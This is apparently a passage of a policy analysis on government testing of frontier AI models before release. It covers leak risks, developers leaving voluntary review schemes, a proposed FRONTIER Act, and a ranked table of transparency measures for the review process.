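According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so any text is likely to be general. A direct agreement between the American and British testers would probably do more to improve access to test results.

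### Leaks and companies that leave

Every new reviewer is another person who could leak a secret or have a laptop stolen. This is a good reason to limit how many people can read the current tasks, and to make them do so in a government building. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose similar limits on auditors, including bans on copying documents or taking them away. The risk of leaks is a weak reason to withhold definitions, partner criteria or yearly figures, because publishing them gives no one access to a model or its tasks.

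A harder objection is that companies can leave a voluntary scheme. If officials demanded audits and published unflattering results, Lantern's developer might stop submitting models, and the government would lose its early warning. Letting companies advertise a completed review, as De Mooy suggests, would give them a reason to stay, and so would clear rules. Publishing a definition that a developer already knew is unlikely to make it leave.

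Fear of another shutdown also keeps companies in the scheme. The FRONTIER Act would limit the government's emergency powers, making it safer for a developer to refuse a review. That would be good for the rule of law but possibly bad for testing, unless Congress also makes some testing compulsory. De Mooy notes that the Congressional Research Service has asked whether the law should require reviews of frontier models.

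### Which measures to adopt first

The table ranks the measures by how much outsiders would learn relative to the security risk. The order is a judgement, and the measures in the middle are close.

| Rank | Measure | Who would learn what, and when | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public definitions, triggers and procedure | Everyone, on publication: which models face review and how officials decide | Very low |
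| 2 | Criteria for trusted partners | Everyone, on publication: who can qualify for early access | Very low |
| 3 | Yearly figures and a log of extensions | Everyone, each year: how many reviews, how long and with what result | Very low |
| 4 | Fingerprints of the benchmark and threshold | Everyone, once officials open them: whether the test changed | Almost none until then |
| 5 | Written reasons and appeal | The developer at once, and the public if officials restrict a model | Low with redactions |
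| 6 | Independent audits of developers | The public, in redacted form, each year | Low to moderate |
| 7 | Inspector-general review | The inspector first, and the public some months later | Low to moderate |
| 8 | Reviewers with clearances | The reviewers before a test is used, and the public only through a short opinion | Moderate |
| 9 | Sharing results with allied institutes | Allied testers before release, and the public if they publish | Moderate |
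| 10 | Release by default after a deadline | The developer: the latest date for a decision | Potentially high if testers run out of time |

The ranking undervalues reviewers with clearances. They come eighth because the public would see little of their work, but they are the only outsiders on the list whose main job would be to judge the quality of the secret test. Release by default comes last because it reveals almost nothing by itself and could put an untested model on sale. It may still be worth adopting to protect developers, if Congress pays for enough testers.

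The White House could adopt the first four measures without a new law. It could start by publishing its existing seven-page framework, with anything that would help an attacker blacked out.
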